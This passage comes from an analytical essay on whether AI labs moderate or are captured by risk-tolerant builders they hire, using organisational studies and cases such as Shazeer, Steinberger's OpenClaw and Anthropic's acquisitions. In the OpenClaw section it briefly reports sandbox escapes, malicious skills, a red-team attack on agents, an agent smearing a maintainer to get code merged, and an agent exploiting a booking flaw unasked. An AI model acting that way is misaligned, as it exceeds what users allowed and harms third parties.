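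Incoming groups seemed to have more influence when they were larger than the group they joined. Advisers also seemed more susceptible if one of the offenders was close to their age or shared their ethnicity. The evidence for these patterns is weaker because each was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a result that strong about one time in ten.

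Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers may learn from each other that misconduct is profitable and how to avoid getting caught. They may also absorb a branch's norms, such as intense competition or a lack of respect for clients. A builder could influence a lab in both ways. People who watch a colleague skip a review and ship a hit product learn the benefits of skipping reviews, but they may not learn about the harm until much later.

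Supporters of hiring builders hope careful colleagues will restrain them, which requires good conduct to spread as well as bad. Dimmock and Gerken (2018), in an article for managers, estimated that each case of misconduct leads on average to another 0.59 cases through its influence on colleagues. In the version republished by the American Association for Physician Leadership, they write that honest employees rarely prompt dishonest ones to make better choices, and that bad behaviour seems easier to learn than good. If that is also true in AI labs, careful colleagues will restrain builders less than supporters hope.

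But the 37% figure doesn't show whether good conduct spreads, because it is the gap between advisers who met colleagues with bad records and advisers who met colleagues with better ones. Bad colleagues could have made the first group worse, good colleagues could have made the second group better, or both. The 2015 draft doesn't describe a more direct test, which would take advisers who already had records and see whether those who joined clean colleagues reoffended less than those who stayed where they were.

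### Two Bolivian microfinance lenders

An advisory firm's staff agree that the firm exists to make money. A safety-focused lab also has a mission that can conflict with making money, as do commercial microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor entrepreneurs and have to cover their costs without exploiting the people they are supposed to help. *Building sustainable hybrid organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compared two of the first such lenders in Bolivia, which hired very different people.

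Banco Solidario, or BancoSol, became a regulated commercial lender in 1992 after the nonprofit behind it could no longer keep up with demand for loans. It hired people from both banking and social work and planned to train them to work together. Its first chief executive, Francisco Otero, spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers". But Battilana and three co-authors wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the two groups resented each other and fought so often that the organisation could hardly operate.

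Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes opened three years later and learned from BancoSol's trouble. It hired university graduates with almost no work experience as loan officers and trained them to care about both the borrowers and the business. It paid them for both the number and the quality of their loans, with standards meant to protect the social mission. This limited its growth at first but proved more sustainable, and BancoSol later adopted a similar approach.

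In BancoSol's first years, both groups of experts kept their original outlooks despite the training, and the result was deadlock, which doesn't look like either moderation or capture. A lab that puts celebrated builders next to committed safety researchers might deadlock too. Some people who want AI to slow down might not mind a lab that can hardly operate, but its managers would, and they would probably be tempted to side with whichever group brought in the revenue.

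According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, hiring everyone from the same sector makes conflict less likely but mission drift much more likely, because people slip back into the habits of their previous work. A lab that hires only experienced product engineers could therefore have little conflict and still drift from its mission.

Frontier labs would find it hard to copy Los Andes. A lender can teach a graduate to assess small loans, but a lab that wants to lead the field needs some people who already know how to train and release frontier models. Growing slowly at first would also put a lab at a serious disadvantage against its competitors. Anthropic seems to be moving away from the Los Andes approach, since Wilmers and colleagues found that junior people made up a falling share of its technical hires.

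Organizations can also avoid deadlock without hiring novices. *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) describes French companies that employ long-term unemployed people and sell what they produce. Social workers wanted these employees to have time for training and help with housing or health, while production supervisors wanted them on the production line. Battilana and colleagues studied these companies between 2003 and 2007. The ones that did well both socially and financially kept the two jobs separate, but had the two groups meet to discuss each trade-off until they agreed.

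A lab could do the same by requiring both its product team and its safety team to approve a launch. It could then hire experts without having to convert them to its views on safety. This would work only if the safety team could block a launch, which it couldn't do if it could be overruled after a week of discussion.

Battilana also describes a grocery chain that promoted managers who valued both its social aims and its profits, and these managers helped the idealists and the capitalists on its staff get along. Digital Data Divide, a social enterprise in Cambodia, tracked results such as how many disadvantaged people it hired and how many of its staff went on to other jobs. Its board once saw from these figures that it was missing its social goals and renewed its focus on them, but an AI lab has no such figure for catastrophes avoided.

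The Bolivian study compares only two lenders, and they differed in more than whom they hired. Los Andes started later, could learn from BancoSol's mistakes, and designed its pay to support its mission. Battilana and Dorado consider hiring and socialisation the crucial early means of building a shared identity, but according to a summary of *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations*, these policies can reduce tension only so far. The study is good evidence that training can fail to convert experienced people, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

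### Executives who bring a strategy with them

Loan officers and financial advisers rarely decide what their employer does next, but senior executives do, and they may repeat what they did in their last job.

Researchers who followed the semiconductor industry over 18 years found that chip companies' decisions to enter new product markets reflected the experience of executives hired from other companies. The newcomers had more influence if they came from research or engineering, had long experience in the industry, or had reported directly to the chief executive at their previous company. They also had more influence if they joined a small top management team or one that had not been in place for long.

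A well-known founder who joins an AI lab often has the engineering background and seniority that were associated with greater influence in chip companies. Their influence may depend on which part of the lab they join. Anthropic's founders have worked together since at least 2021, so this evidence suggests a newcomer would find the company's top leadership fairly hard to influence. A small product group set up a few months ago would be much easier to influence.

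Kraatz and Moore (2002), in *Executive migration and institutional change*, studied a change that bears more directly on an organisation's mission. American liberal arts colleges traditionally offer a broad education, but during the 1970s and 1980s some adopted professional programmes, which train students for particular occupations. The programmes were controversial at these colleges. They found that a college was more likely to adopt such programmes if its president had recently come from a college that already had them, or from a college of lower status.

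Presidents from colleges with professional programmes had seen them in operation and may not have thought of them as a threat. Similarly, a builder from a company that tests its agents for a week may regard that as normal and not realise they are asking the lab to lower its standards. The effect of coming from a lower-status college is harder to explain. Perhaps those presidents felt less attached to the traditional idea of a liberal arts college, or had worried more about enrolment.

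Both findings have the same weakness because the employer chose the newcomer. A company that has already decided to make memory chips will look for somebody who has made them. Trustees who want a business programme may choose a president who has run one. The newcomer is then carrying out other people's decision, and the employer might have made the same change with a different hire.

The third camp would say the same about AI labs. When OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, Sam Altman immediately announced that Steinberger would work on personal agents, so OpenAI had evidently already decided that it wanted them. But the person who carries out a decision can affect how quickly and carefully it is done. We can't learn much about that from the chip study or the college study, because they recorded whether an organisation entered a market or adopted a programme, not how carefully it did so.

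### Financial firms that hired their regulators

Cautious newcomers might make an employer more careful if bold ones can make it bolder. Financial firms that hire former regulators offer a way to test this, and the debate about them resembles the one about AI builders. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), supporters say ex-regulators help companies comply with the rules, while critics worry that hiring them leaves public officials open to capture by the industry.

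*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined firms' risk after they hired people from American financial regulators between 2001 and 2015. Of the 994 listed firms in its sample, 31% had at least one such person on the board or in upper management, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*.

One measure in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* was idiosyncratic volatility, which is how much a company's share price moves for reasons specific to that company. In the quarter after a firm hired an ex-regulator, this was lower by about 7.5% of its average. A share that normally moved by 2% a day for company-specific reasons would move by about 1.85% instead. According to the journal's summary, the firms also reduced their reliance on borrowed money. Chief risk officers and board-level risk committees were more common at firms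 with ex-regulators.

The fall in risk depended on who the newcomer was and why they were there:

- Most of the results were stronger when the newcomer came from an agency that monitors firms' risk levels, such as the Federal Reserve, than from one that mainly polices markets.
- Risk did not fall in this way when a firm hired an executive with no regulatory experience, or one from an agency that didn't regulate the firm.
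- It did not fall when a firm's existing chief executive gained regulatory experience by winning election as a Federal Reserve director.

The last case suggests that regulatory experience alone isn't enough. Shive and Forster think that firms often hire ex-regulators because the firms see a need to reduce their risk, perhaps after pressure from the regulator. If so, the firm has already decided to become more careful and hires somebody who knows how. The newcomer may be necessary for the change but not its original cause. Still, an existing chief executive with a second role is quite different from a new colleague, so the last case doesn't prove that a cautious newcomer would have no effect on a reluctant firm.

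Firms might instead hire ex-regulators to get easier treatment. Shive and Forster found little evidence of fewer enforcement actions or lower fines around the time of the hire, though they could see only actions that regulators had made public.

Investors seemed to like these appointments. On the day a firm announced one, its share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to the industry, while other changes among the top three executives brought no such gain. This may be partly because regulators can make carelessness expensive for a bank. If an AI lab's shareholders mainly expect growth, they might be less pleased by an appointment that signals caution.

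### When newcomers changed their employer

The five studies measured different things, so we can't combine their results into one estimate. They do suggest some conditions that make a newcomer's influence stronger or weaker.

| Condition | Evidence of stronger influence | Evidence of limits or exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Chip executives who had reported to a chief executive had more influence | Advisers influenced colleagues without supervising them |
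| Size of the group | Larger incoming branches seemed to influence advisers more | A single college president could be enough |
| Prior experience | Chip executives with long industry experience had more influence | Graduates at Los Andes took on the lender's outlook |
| Existing rules | Misconduct spread among advisers although rules already forbade it | French social workers and supervisors had to settle trade-offs together |

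A person's rank seems to matter most for decisions that the whole organisation makes, such as which products to offer. Sitting in the same office may be enough to influence colleagues' everyday conduct. A lab that gives a builder no authority over launches could therefore protect its launch decisions, but the builder's teammates could still start skipping checks.

The evidence on group size makes it harder to decide whether to split up a startup's team after an acquihire. Carroll and Harrison's simulation gave a reason to split it, because members who stay together may keep their old habits longer. But if those habits are bad, splitting the team exposes more of the lab's existing staff to them. Dimmock and colleagues' results suggest this exposure matters even when only one person in the incoming group has a bad record. A lab might do better to keep the team together at first, under a manager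 it trusts, and see how the team works.

Experience made newcomers more useful and harder to change. This is a problem for supporters of hiring builders, since a lab wants builders for their experience. However, the finding applies equally to people whose experience taught them to be careful. The ex-regulators brought their habits too, so a lab worried about its builders could put someone with a safety background in charge of one of its products.

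The advisers' case also gives reason for caution about relying on written rules. Everyone in the comparison worked under the same laws, but misconduct still varied with the colleagues they met. The researchers also considered whether poor controls at particular branches could explain the result. If so, the effect should have been much weaker among advisers at the buying firm, whose procedures probably survived the merger. It was not much weaker among them.

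### How well these cases stand in for AI risk

Misconduct by financial advisers is a reasonable stand-in for shortcuts one engineer can take alone, such as merging code without reading it or giving an agent more access than it needs. It is a poorer stand-in for releasing a powerful model early. An adviser who cheats a client breaks a rule, usually for personal gain, and the client may notice and complain. Many people have to approve a release, and it can be dangerous even if it breaks no rule. Most builders also sincerely believe their work is good for the public, while presumably few advisers who trade in secret to earn commissions believe that about what they do.

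The studies of chip companies and colleges are more useful for predicting what kinds of product a lab will make. If a lab hires several people who have built autonomous agents, we should expect it to release more agents, but we can't infer that it will test them less.

Financial risk is a closer comparison because banks, like labs, have to decide how much danger to accept in return for growth. But daily share price movements are a poor guide to rare disasters. A bank's share price can stay steady for years while the bank builds up a position that could ruin it, and an AI lab could have a long run of successful launches before a catastrophic one. The study also concerns cautious people joining firms that were probably looking for caution. Applying it to builders means assuming that the effect is equally strong in reverse, which none of these studies tested.

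The microfinance lenders' divided purpose most resembles a lab's, but their staff got much better feedback. A loan officer can see within months whether borrowers are repaying and whether their businesses are doing well. Lab staff who disagree about the chance of catastrophe may never see a result that settles the question, so their disagreements could last longer than those at BancoSol.

All of this evidence is also better at detecting capture than moderation. The researchers mostly measured what happened to the employer or to the people who already worked there. They didn't find out what the chip executives or college presidents would have done in other jobs, which is what supporters of hiring builders need to know. A college that adopted a business programme under its new president had changed, but the president might have set up more of them somewhere else.

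## What happened after labs hired startup founders and their teams

Noam Shazeer's career offers a comparison that those studies lacked, because he worked on chatbots at Google, then at his own startup, and then at Google again. Google wasn't founded as a safety lab, and its caution may have been meant to protect its reputation as much as the public. But for a time it refused to release the kind of product that Shazeer then released through his startup.

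### Shazeer at Google, at Character.AI and back at Google

Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. In 2020 he helped develop Meena, a chatbot that outperformed comparable systems. Google kept it from the public because of the risks, according to Huxiu's *Transformer论文作者Noam Shazeer宣布加入OpenAI* (2026). Shazeer was unhappy with that decision and left in 2021 with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, to found Character.AI.

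Character.AI's app let people chat with invented characters. In 2023 the company raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation, and people downloaded the mobile app more than 1.7 million times in its first week. Teenagers could use it, and some of their parents later sued. A mother in Florida brought the best-known case in October 2024, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February, when Shazeer was still chief executive. Long Yue reported in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI* that in the first half of 2026 the company agreed to settle several suits in which families linked its chatbots to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. These settlements do not establish that the chatbots caused the harm.

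Google brought Shazeer back in August 2024. The deal, reported at about $2.7 billion, included De Freitas and part of their research team, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Quartz (2026) reported that Google received non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology, so the startup could keep using it. Shazeer led the Gemini models with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, then left for OpenAI in June 2026, after 22 months. He joined as head of architecture research, which covers the basic design of models, according to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI* (2026).

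| Period | What the public could use | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Google, until 2021 | Nothing from Meena | Google withheld it because of the risks |
| Character.AI, 2021 to 2024 | A chatbot app open to teenagers | The founders decided what to release. The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after they had left |
| Google, 2024 to 2026 | Gemini models | Several departments reviewed conversational products, which could take months |

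The comparison supports the view that the employer matters, because the same person worked on broadly similar technology and whether the public got it depended on who had the power to release it. Shazeer took fewer risks at Google than outside it. That counts as moderation, but it lasted only while he stayed, and he doesn't seem to have adopted Google's approach. Huxiu attributes his second departure partly to slow reviews, and argues that OpenAI's quick launches suited his wish to get technology to users. This is a journalist's interpretation, and Shazeer's announcement gave no such reason, but it fits what he did in 2021.

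By blocking Meena, Google kept one chatbot off the market but also lost someone who was eager to launch another. Character.AI then offered its chatbots to teenagers, and Google's reviewers had no say in it. A lab's veto is much less effective if the builder can take the idea to investors instead.

Rehiring Shazeer did little for Character.AI's users, because the app kept running without him and any care he took over Gemini did not help them. Character.AI imposed its main restriction on minors 15 months after he left.

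Shazeer probably didn't make Google less cautious about chatbots, because competition had already done so. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023, after ChatGPT's success and 17 months before he returned.

Whether he made Google much stronger is also unclear. Huxiu's coverage stresses how scarce researchers like him are, and its later commentary credits him with helping Gemini match ChatGPT on several tests. The Decoder, however, wrote that Google's reasoning models still lagged behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Dean left in August 2026 with three other senior colleagues. Google had therefore lost two of Gemini's three leaders within about two months.

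The deal may also have made leaving more attractive to builders who had no part in it. Shazeer owned an estimated 30% to 40% of Character.AI and reportedly made between $750 million and $1 billion, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer*. An engineer whose lab has blocked a launch could conclude that the best response is to quit, launch the product anyway and wait for the lab to offer a deal to return, though few would do as well as Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer.

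### Whether moving Steinberger moved the risk

OpenClaw also continued after its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI. It is harder to withdraw than an app because anyone can copy the code and run it on their own computer. Hiring him could change later versions of OpenClaw and whatever he built at OpenAI, but it could not make existing copies less dangerous.

The existing copies had serious problems. By the time of the hire, researchers had found vulnerabilities, badly configured installations and malicious *skills*, according to Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI*. A skill is an add-on that can combine instructions for the agent with code for it to run. UNU's *From laptop to organization* reports that in early 2026, 135,000 installations were exposed to the internet and 12% of the community skills on ClawHub, the project's marketplace, contained malicious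 code.

Few people were checking for such flaws. The day after the hire, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that AISLE's automated system had found 15 vulnerabilities in a couple of weeks. AISLE is a security company and was advertising its product, but its claim that OpenClaw lacked auditors fits Steinberger's account. Fortune (2026) reported that he had told an interviewer he was acting as his own legal and security team and was so exhausted that he nearly deleted the project. He was also losing up to $10,000 a month on it.

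Safety was one of several reasons he gave for joining OpenAI. On his blog, steipete, he wrote that OpenClaw could become a huge company but that this didn't excite him, since he had already spent 13 years building one. He also wanted access to the latest models and research, and thought he and OpenAI shared a vision. Because he says he didn't want to run a large company, it is less likely that hiring him prevented OpenClaw from becoming a large, careless one.

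OpenClaw itself went to a nonprofit foundation, which started work in July 2026. The announcement on OpenClaw's website names ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, and lists OpenAI among the major donors. It says the software will stay open and independent, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". Steinberger has therefore kept his role at OpenClaw while also leading a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs.

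In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's website, he described how the project's habits changed. He reported that the project received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. The flaws they fixed included ways for an agent to escape its *sandbox*, a closed-off area meant to limit what it can reach, and mistakes in how it handled the user's approvals. Some fixes took features away from ordinary users.

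Steinberger, who had boasted of shipping code he didn't read, used to release new versions alone. Now a foundation employee works with him on each release, which has to pass automated checks and get a sign-off. This is the best evidence in any of these cases of a builder adopting more careful habits.

OpenAI deserves some of the credit. It pays for computing and gave the project Codex Security, which searches for flaws. Users can also run OpenClaw through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which gives them Codex's controls over individual actions. Some of OpenAI's safeguards therefore extend to software it doesn't own, whereas supporters of hiring builders usually imagine a lab's safeguards restraining the person inside the lab.

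But companies that didn't employ Steinberger also helped improve OpenClaw. Nvidia contributed engineers, Tencent added full-time maintainers who work on security, and Microsoft and GitHub supported it through a fund for open-source projects. They helped because OpenClaw had become popular and businesses had begun to rely on it, so much of the improvement would probably have happened even if he had stayed in Vienna.

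Version 2.0, released in August, has more protections. According to TechSpot, it hides passwords and other credentials from the model, and approval for an automated task expires if the task changes. The installer also stops anyone from putting OpenClaw on a network without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. In September, ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported that the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two high-severity and none critical, and that the project had fixed everything it could act on. The audit was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws.

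OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default. Steinberger thinks OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that groups should separate their agents and turn sandboxing on. In a February paper, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger complained that they had disabled OpenClaw's guardrails, given the agents broad powers and used no sandbox. His complaint about the guardrails is fair, but his complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because users who accept the default settings don't have a sandbox either.

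The dangers have continued since the hire. In November 2026, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reported that researchers at the security company Acronis had found more than 575 skills that posed as useful tools but installed programs that stole information, mined cryptocurrency or gave attackers access to the computer. This count doesn't show whether ClawHub has become safer since early 2026, because the earlier figure was a percentage and some of the 575 skills may be old.

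Some of the harm falls on people who never installed OpenClaw. In February, Willison (2026) described an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer's reputation to get its code accepted, and asked people running anything like OpenClaw not to let it do this. In the summer, according to TechSpot, an Australian user asked an OpenClaw agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a flaw in the gym's booking software to jump the queue without being asked to. Hiding a user's passwords would not prevent either kind of harm.

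OpenAI's own agents appear to have tighter limits. When it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, OpenAI stressed that the user decides what the agent can access and when it needs approval, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. Outsiders can't tell whether Steinberger had anything to do with these limits, as with dots, the personal agent that OpenAI launched in September. OpenAI had already built an agent called Operator before he arrived.

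Anthropic and Microsoft have launched similar agents without hiring Steinberger. TechSpot argues that rivals adopted OpenClaw's design, and Microsoft built its Scout agent on OpenClaw's public code. This weakens the case that a lab can contain a risky design by hiring its designer. It also suggests that OpenAI would have launched a general-purpose agent in 2026 without him, though perhaps later.

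### The teams Anthropic took on

Anthropic's best-known startup deals are weaker evidence against hiring risk-tolerant builders, because nothing public shows that the people it took on from Humanloop, Bun or Vercept fit that description. They made useful software, and no one seems to have accused them of releasing it with unusually few checks.

Humanloop came closest to being a safety company. It helped businesses manage and evaluate their AI applications, including testing whether they worked before customers used them. In August 2025 its three cofounders and several of its engineers and researchers joined Anthropic, which didn't buy the company's assets or intellectual property (Bowden, 2025, *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*). Humanloop closed its platform soon afterwards. The founders said their mission had always been "the safe and rapid adoption of AI".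 Safety and speed can conflict, but a business that sells testing tools has a commercial reason to take safety seriously. The new hires brought experience of what large customers need, and the safety benefit depends on whether Anthropic uses that experience to test its products or mainly to sell them.

In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, a tool that runs and packages programs written in JavaScript. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, already depended on it. Anthropic said at the time that Bun would remain open source and that its team would keep developing it. Making JavaScript run faster doesn't require any particular view about AI catastrophe. The deal should make Claude Code faster and more reliable, and there is no obvious way for it to change how Anthropic tests its models.

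Vercept is the most relevant of the three because it built agents. Its app, Vy, could read a computer screen and do tasks such as entering data or organising files. Anthropic announced its purchase of Vercept in February 2026, about a week after OpenAI hired Steinberger, and the team moved to work on Claude's ability to use a computer. Vercept told users that Vy would shut down within 30 days and suggested they try Claude instead, according to GeekWire.

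An agent that controls someone's desktop can do a lot of damage, so Vy and OpenClaw carried some of the same risks. But most of Vercept's founders came from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute, and Anthropic praised them for having "spent years thinking carefully" about how AI can use ordinary software, though companies tend to praise people they have just hired. Still, building a powerful product isn't evidence of carelessness, particularly when Anthropic was already building the same kind of product.

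Unlike hiring Steinberger, closing Vy removed a product from the market. Any flaws in Vy stopped mattering once nobody could use it, and its users had a reason to move to a product that Anthropic's rules covered. If a lab wants an acquihire to reduce risk, what happens to the startup's product may matter more than how the founders behave afterwards. A lab can close an app that runs on the startup's servers, but it can't recall code that people have already copied.

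The purchase also removed a competitor that seems to have been doing well. Kiana Ehsani, Vercept's chief executive, said the company had a successful product and enough money to continue, and that its mission drove the decision. Oren Etzioni, a cofounder and early investor, called the outcome "sad", told GeekWire that "we're basically throwing in the towel", and was unhappy with how the process had unfolded. Even at a company with about 20 employees, the founders disagreed about selling, and the other staff presumably had less say.

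All three deals most resemble the outcome in which the lab builds faster but neither the people nor the lab's standards change. Anthropic gained people who could improve products it already sold, and they had no known recklessness for it to moderate.

### Whether acquired staff stay

People who arrive through an acquisition often leave soon afterwards. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher, used US Census Bureau data from 1990 to 2011 to compare 230,000 workers from 3,700 startup acquisitions with 1.6 million regular hires, according to his summary in Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*.

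An early version of the study found that 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience, as Somers reported in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*. At those rates, a team of 20, about the size of Vercept, would lose six or seven people in the first year instead of two or three.

Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, attributed the gap to most acquired employees having no say in the deal. A regular hire applies to a company, meets the staff and accepts an offer, but an acquisition can leave a startup employee working for a large company they would never have applied to. The lab also takes them on as a group, so it may not have interviewed each of them for culture fit.

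The published version, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), gives a more mixed account. Kim found support both for poor fit as a reason acquired workers leave and for a reason they stay, which is that they bring things that make them more productive, such as colleagues they already work well with. A lab that wants to retain a team may therefore have to keep it together. Karim, Özdemir and Boyacıoğlu (2023) note in *Acqui-hires* that buyers break up more than 20% of acquihired teams.

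So if a lab splits up a risk-tolerant team, members who value working together may leave before they learn any new habits.

Early exits most directly weaken a lab's moderating effect on the people it hires, because its rules stop applying to them the day they leave. A third of an acquired team may also leave before the lab has finished influencing them, even if it influences newcomers as quickly as the firm in the email study did.

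Short stays also make capture less likely, because someone who leaves after eight months has had little time to be promoted, choose staff or change a rule. But if a founder launches a popular product in that time, the lab may still have customers who depend on it after the founder leaves.

Those who leave may also compete with their former employer. Kim's example is Hybritech, a San Diego biotechnology company that the drug maker Eli Lilly bought. People from Hybritech later built companies that competed with Lilly. An AI lab that buys a startup and then frustrates its staff could end up with several risk-tolerant competitors instead of one.

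Kim's averages may not describe the founders at the centre of this dispute. Founders usually negotiate the deal, so they have a choice their employees lack, and buyers often pay them to stay. Steinberger and the Humanloop staff also joined labs that did not buy their companies, which makes them more like regular hires. According to Cawley's report, Steinberger was still at OpenAI in October, eight months after he joined. Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years despite leading its most important AI project.

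Companies sometimes buy a startup mainly to keep its team from a rival. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, built a mathematical model in which either of two competing firms can buy a startup from an unrelated market. A firm may buy the startup even if the purchase loses money, because it would lose more if its rival got the team. The acquired employees can then end up where they are less useful, and their jobs become less secure.

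Economists regard that as waste. Someone worried about AI might disagree, since a builder with little to do at a cautious lab releases nothing dangerous. But this works only while the builder stays idle, and people who like shipping products are unlikely to do that for long. Under the same model, a careless lab also has the same reason to hoard careful people.

### What a comparison group would add

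A cautious employer can restrain a strong-willed builder, as Google did with Meena. Hiring a founder doesn't always take a risky product away from the public, since Character.AI and OpenClaw both stayed available. But we would need a comparison group to estimate how much difference a hire made.

*Acquired employees versus hired employees* (2021) studies retention by matching people who arrived through acquisitions with people the same companies hired directly in the same year. A badly run company or a bad year for the industry therefore can't explain a difference between the two groups.

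A study of risk could copy that design by matching an acquired team with an ordinary team at the same lab that was building a similar product. It would compare how long each team tested its product, how often each received an exception to a rule, and how many incidents each product caused. The lab would have to supply most of the data.

Comparing Shazeer's two periods at Google controls for who he is but not for when he worked there. In 2020 chatbots like Meena were still mostly research projects, but by 2024 every large AI company offered one to the public. Google would have treated his work differently on his return even if he had not founded a startup in between.

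The choice of cases is also a problem, because we know about Shazeer and Steinberger through products that became famous, partly for going wrong. Journalists have no reason to write about a careless founder who joins a lab, follows its rules and builds something forgettable. They are also unlikely to hear about one who quietly persuades colleagues to drop a test. The first kind of hire would be evidence for moderation and the second for capture, and we can't tell from the famous cases which is more common.

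Researchers outside OpenAI could now make a rough comparison between OpenClaw and similar projects whose creators stayed outside the big labs. Other agents that people run on their own computers have appeared since, including Hermes and smaller clones of OpenClaw. Researchers could check how quickly each project fixed its flaws, whether its sandbox was on by default, and how many malicious add-ons it removed. They would have to adjust for OpenClaw's fame, which attracts both more attackers and more help. If the independent projects improved about as quickly as OpenClaw after that adjustment, hiring Steinberger probably did little for OpenClaw's safety.

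## Who joins and who leaves as the labs grow

Startup founders are a tiny share of the people a lab hires. Most recruits answer a job advertisement and get no press coverage. If newcomers change a lab mainly through their numbers, these recruits matter most, and Anthropic has hired them very quickly. When Vendrov started there in late 2022, the office held about forty people. Four years later, Nolan put the staff at more than 5,000.

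### From forty people to five thousand

Even the forty had joined for different reasons. Vendrov recalls a lunch at which somebody said they were all there because they were worried about x-risk (existential risk, which includes human extinction and other permanent disasters). A teammate replied that some of them thought the technology was "really cool" and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on. Vendrov gives only the gist of what people said, and one lunch is weak evidence. But it suggests that Anthropic employed some enthusiastic builders from early on, and that admitting to being one was slightly embarrassing.

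Early Anthropic was more commercial than people now tend to remember. By November 2022, Vendrov had found that it was pursuing "boring use cases like automating customer support" to earn revenue, so that it could raise more money and train bigger models. *Machine Gods* (Roose and Newton, 2026) describes fewer than 200 workers in a cramped office who obsessed over AI safety and viewed business as an afterthought. At least one cofounder disliked luxury, although the company wanted revenue. When it brought in a sushi chef one evening, he complained on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would rather have rice and beans. Anyone who compares today's Anthropic with an imagined founding group that cared only about safety will overstate how far the company has moved.

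Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 by late that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. Vendrov's figure of forty may therefore include only the people he saw around him, or the company may have doubled in a few months. OpenAI grew from 375 people in February 2023 to 770 over much the same period. If nobody left either company, about 72% of Anthropic's staff and half of OpenAI's had been there less than a year by late 2023.

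Fortune published conflicting counts of Anthropic's staff in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*, reported 2,500 employees in June, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported "more than 2,500" in late August. Nolan reported twice as many in November. Anthropic may have doubled its staff in three months, but Fortune more likely repeated an old number, since the June article was a new version of one from February. If 2,500 was right in February, the company doubled in about nine months.

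Anthropic's growth from 300 to 5,000 people in three years means its staff multiplied by about 2.5 each year. The worked example of dilution, in which average commitment fell from 0.9 to 0.64 over three years, assumed the same rate. Its growth rate is therefore realistic for Anthropic, but its figures for how committed recruits are and how quickly they adapt are still guesses. Even if all 300 people from late 2023 had stayed, they would now be about 6% of the staff, and Zarkesh, who joined in October 2024, already counts as "an early employee".

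Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been at Anthropic for about nine months. If nobody leaves, half of a growing company's staff will have arrived since it was half its current size, which at Anthropic's growth rate was about nine months ago. Growth alone can therefore explain the estimate, so it isn't evidence that people don't stay. Zarkesh, a former employee, writes that few people leave. This is one person's impression, but the growth figures don't contradict it.

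The group that makes decisions about models has also changed less than headcount suggests. In August, Fore found more than 500 open roles at Anthropic, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. A salesperson who has never thought about catastrophe lowers the staff's average worry but doesn't train models or approve their release. Sales staff can still add to the pressure for a launch, because they make promises to customers. Security staff may push the other way, and even those with no opinion about superintelligence can spend every working day stopping people from stealing dangerous models.

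### The question about the stock going to zero

Anthropic controls who joins mainly through its culture interview, which a nominated employee holds with every candidate. Axios' *Scoop* describes an applicant who was asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up on AI because it was too dangerous and its shares became worthless. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

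Accounts differ on how long this has been going on, possibly because the culture interview is older than the stock question. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in an older video that the company had held a culture interview "since day one". Two former employees told Axios that the stock question was not always part of the process, and posts on Blind, an anonymous site where people discuss their employers, suggest that candidates were getting it in 2025. A later start for the question would make sense, because there is little reason to ask candidates about losing a fortune in shares until they expect to make one.

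According to one unnamed source familiar with the matter, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. He sounded more confident in public. In a February 2026 interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said he spent a third or perhaps 40% of his time on culture, and that staff had faith that "everyone else there is working for the right reason". He may have become less confident as the company grew. If the source is right, Amodei agrees with the opponents of these hires that it matters who joins, at least as far as their motives go.

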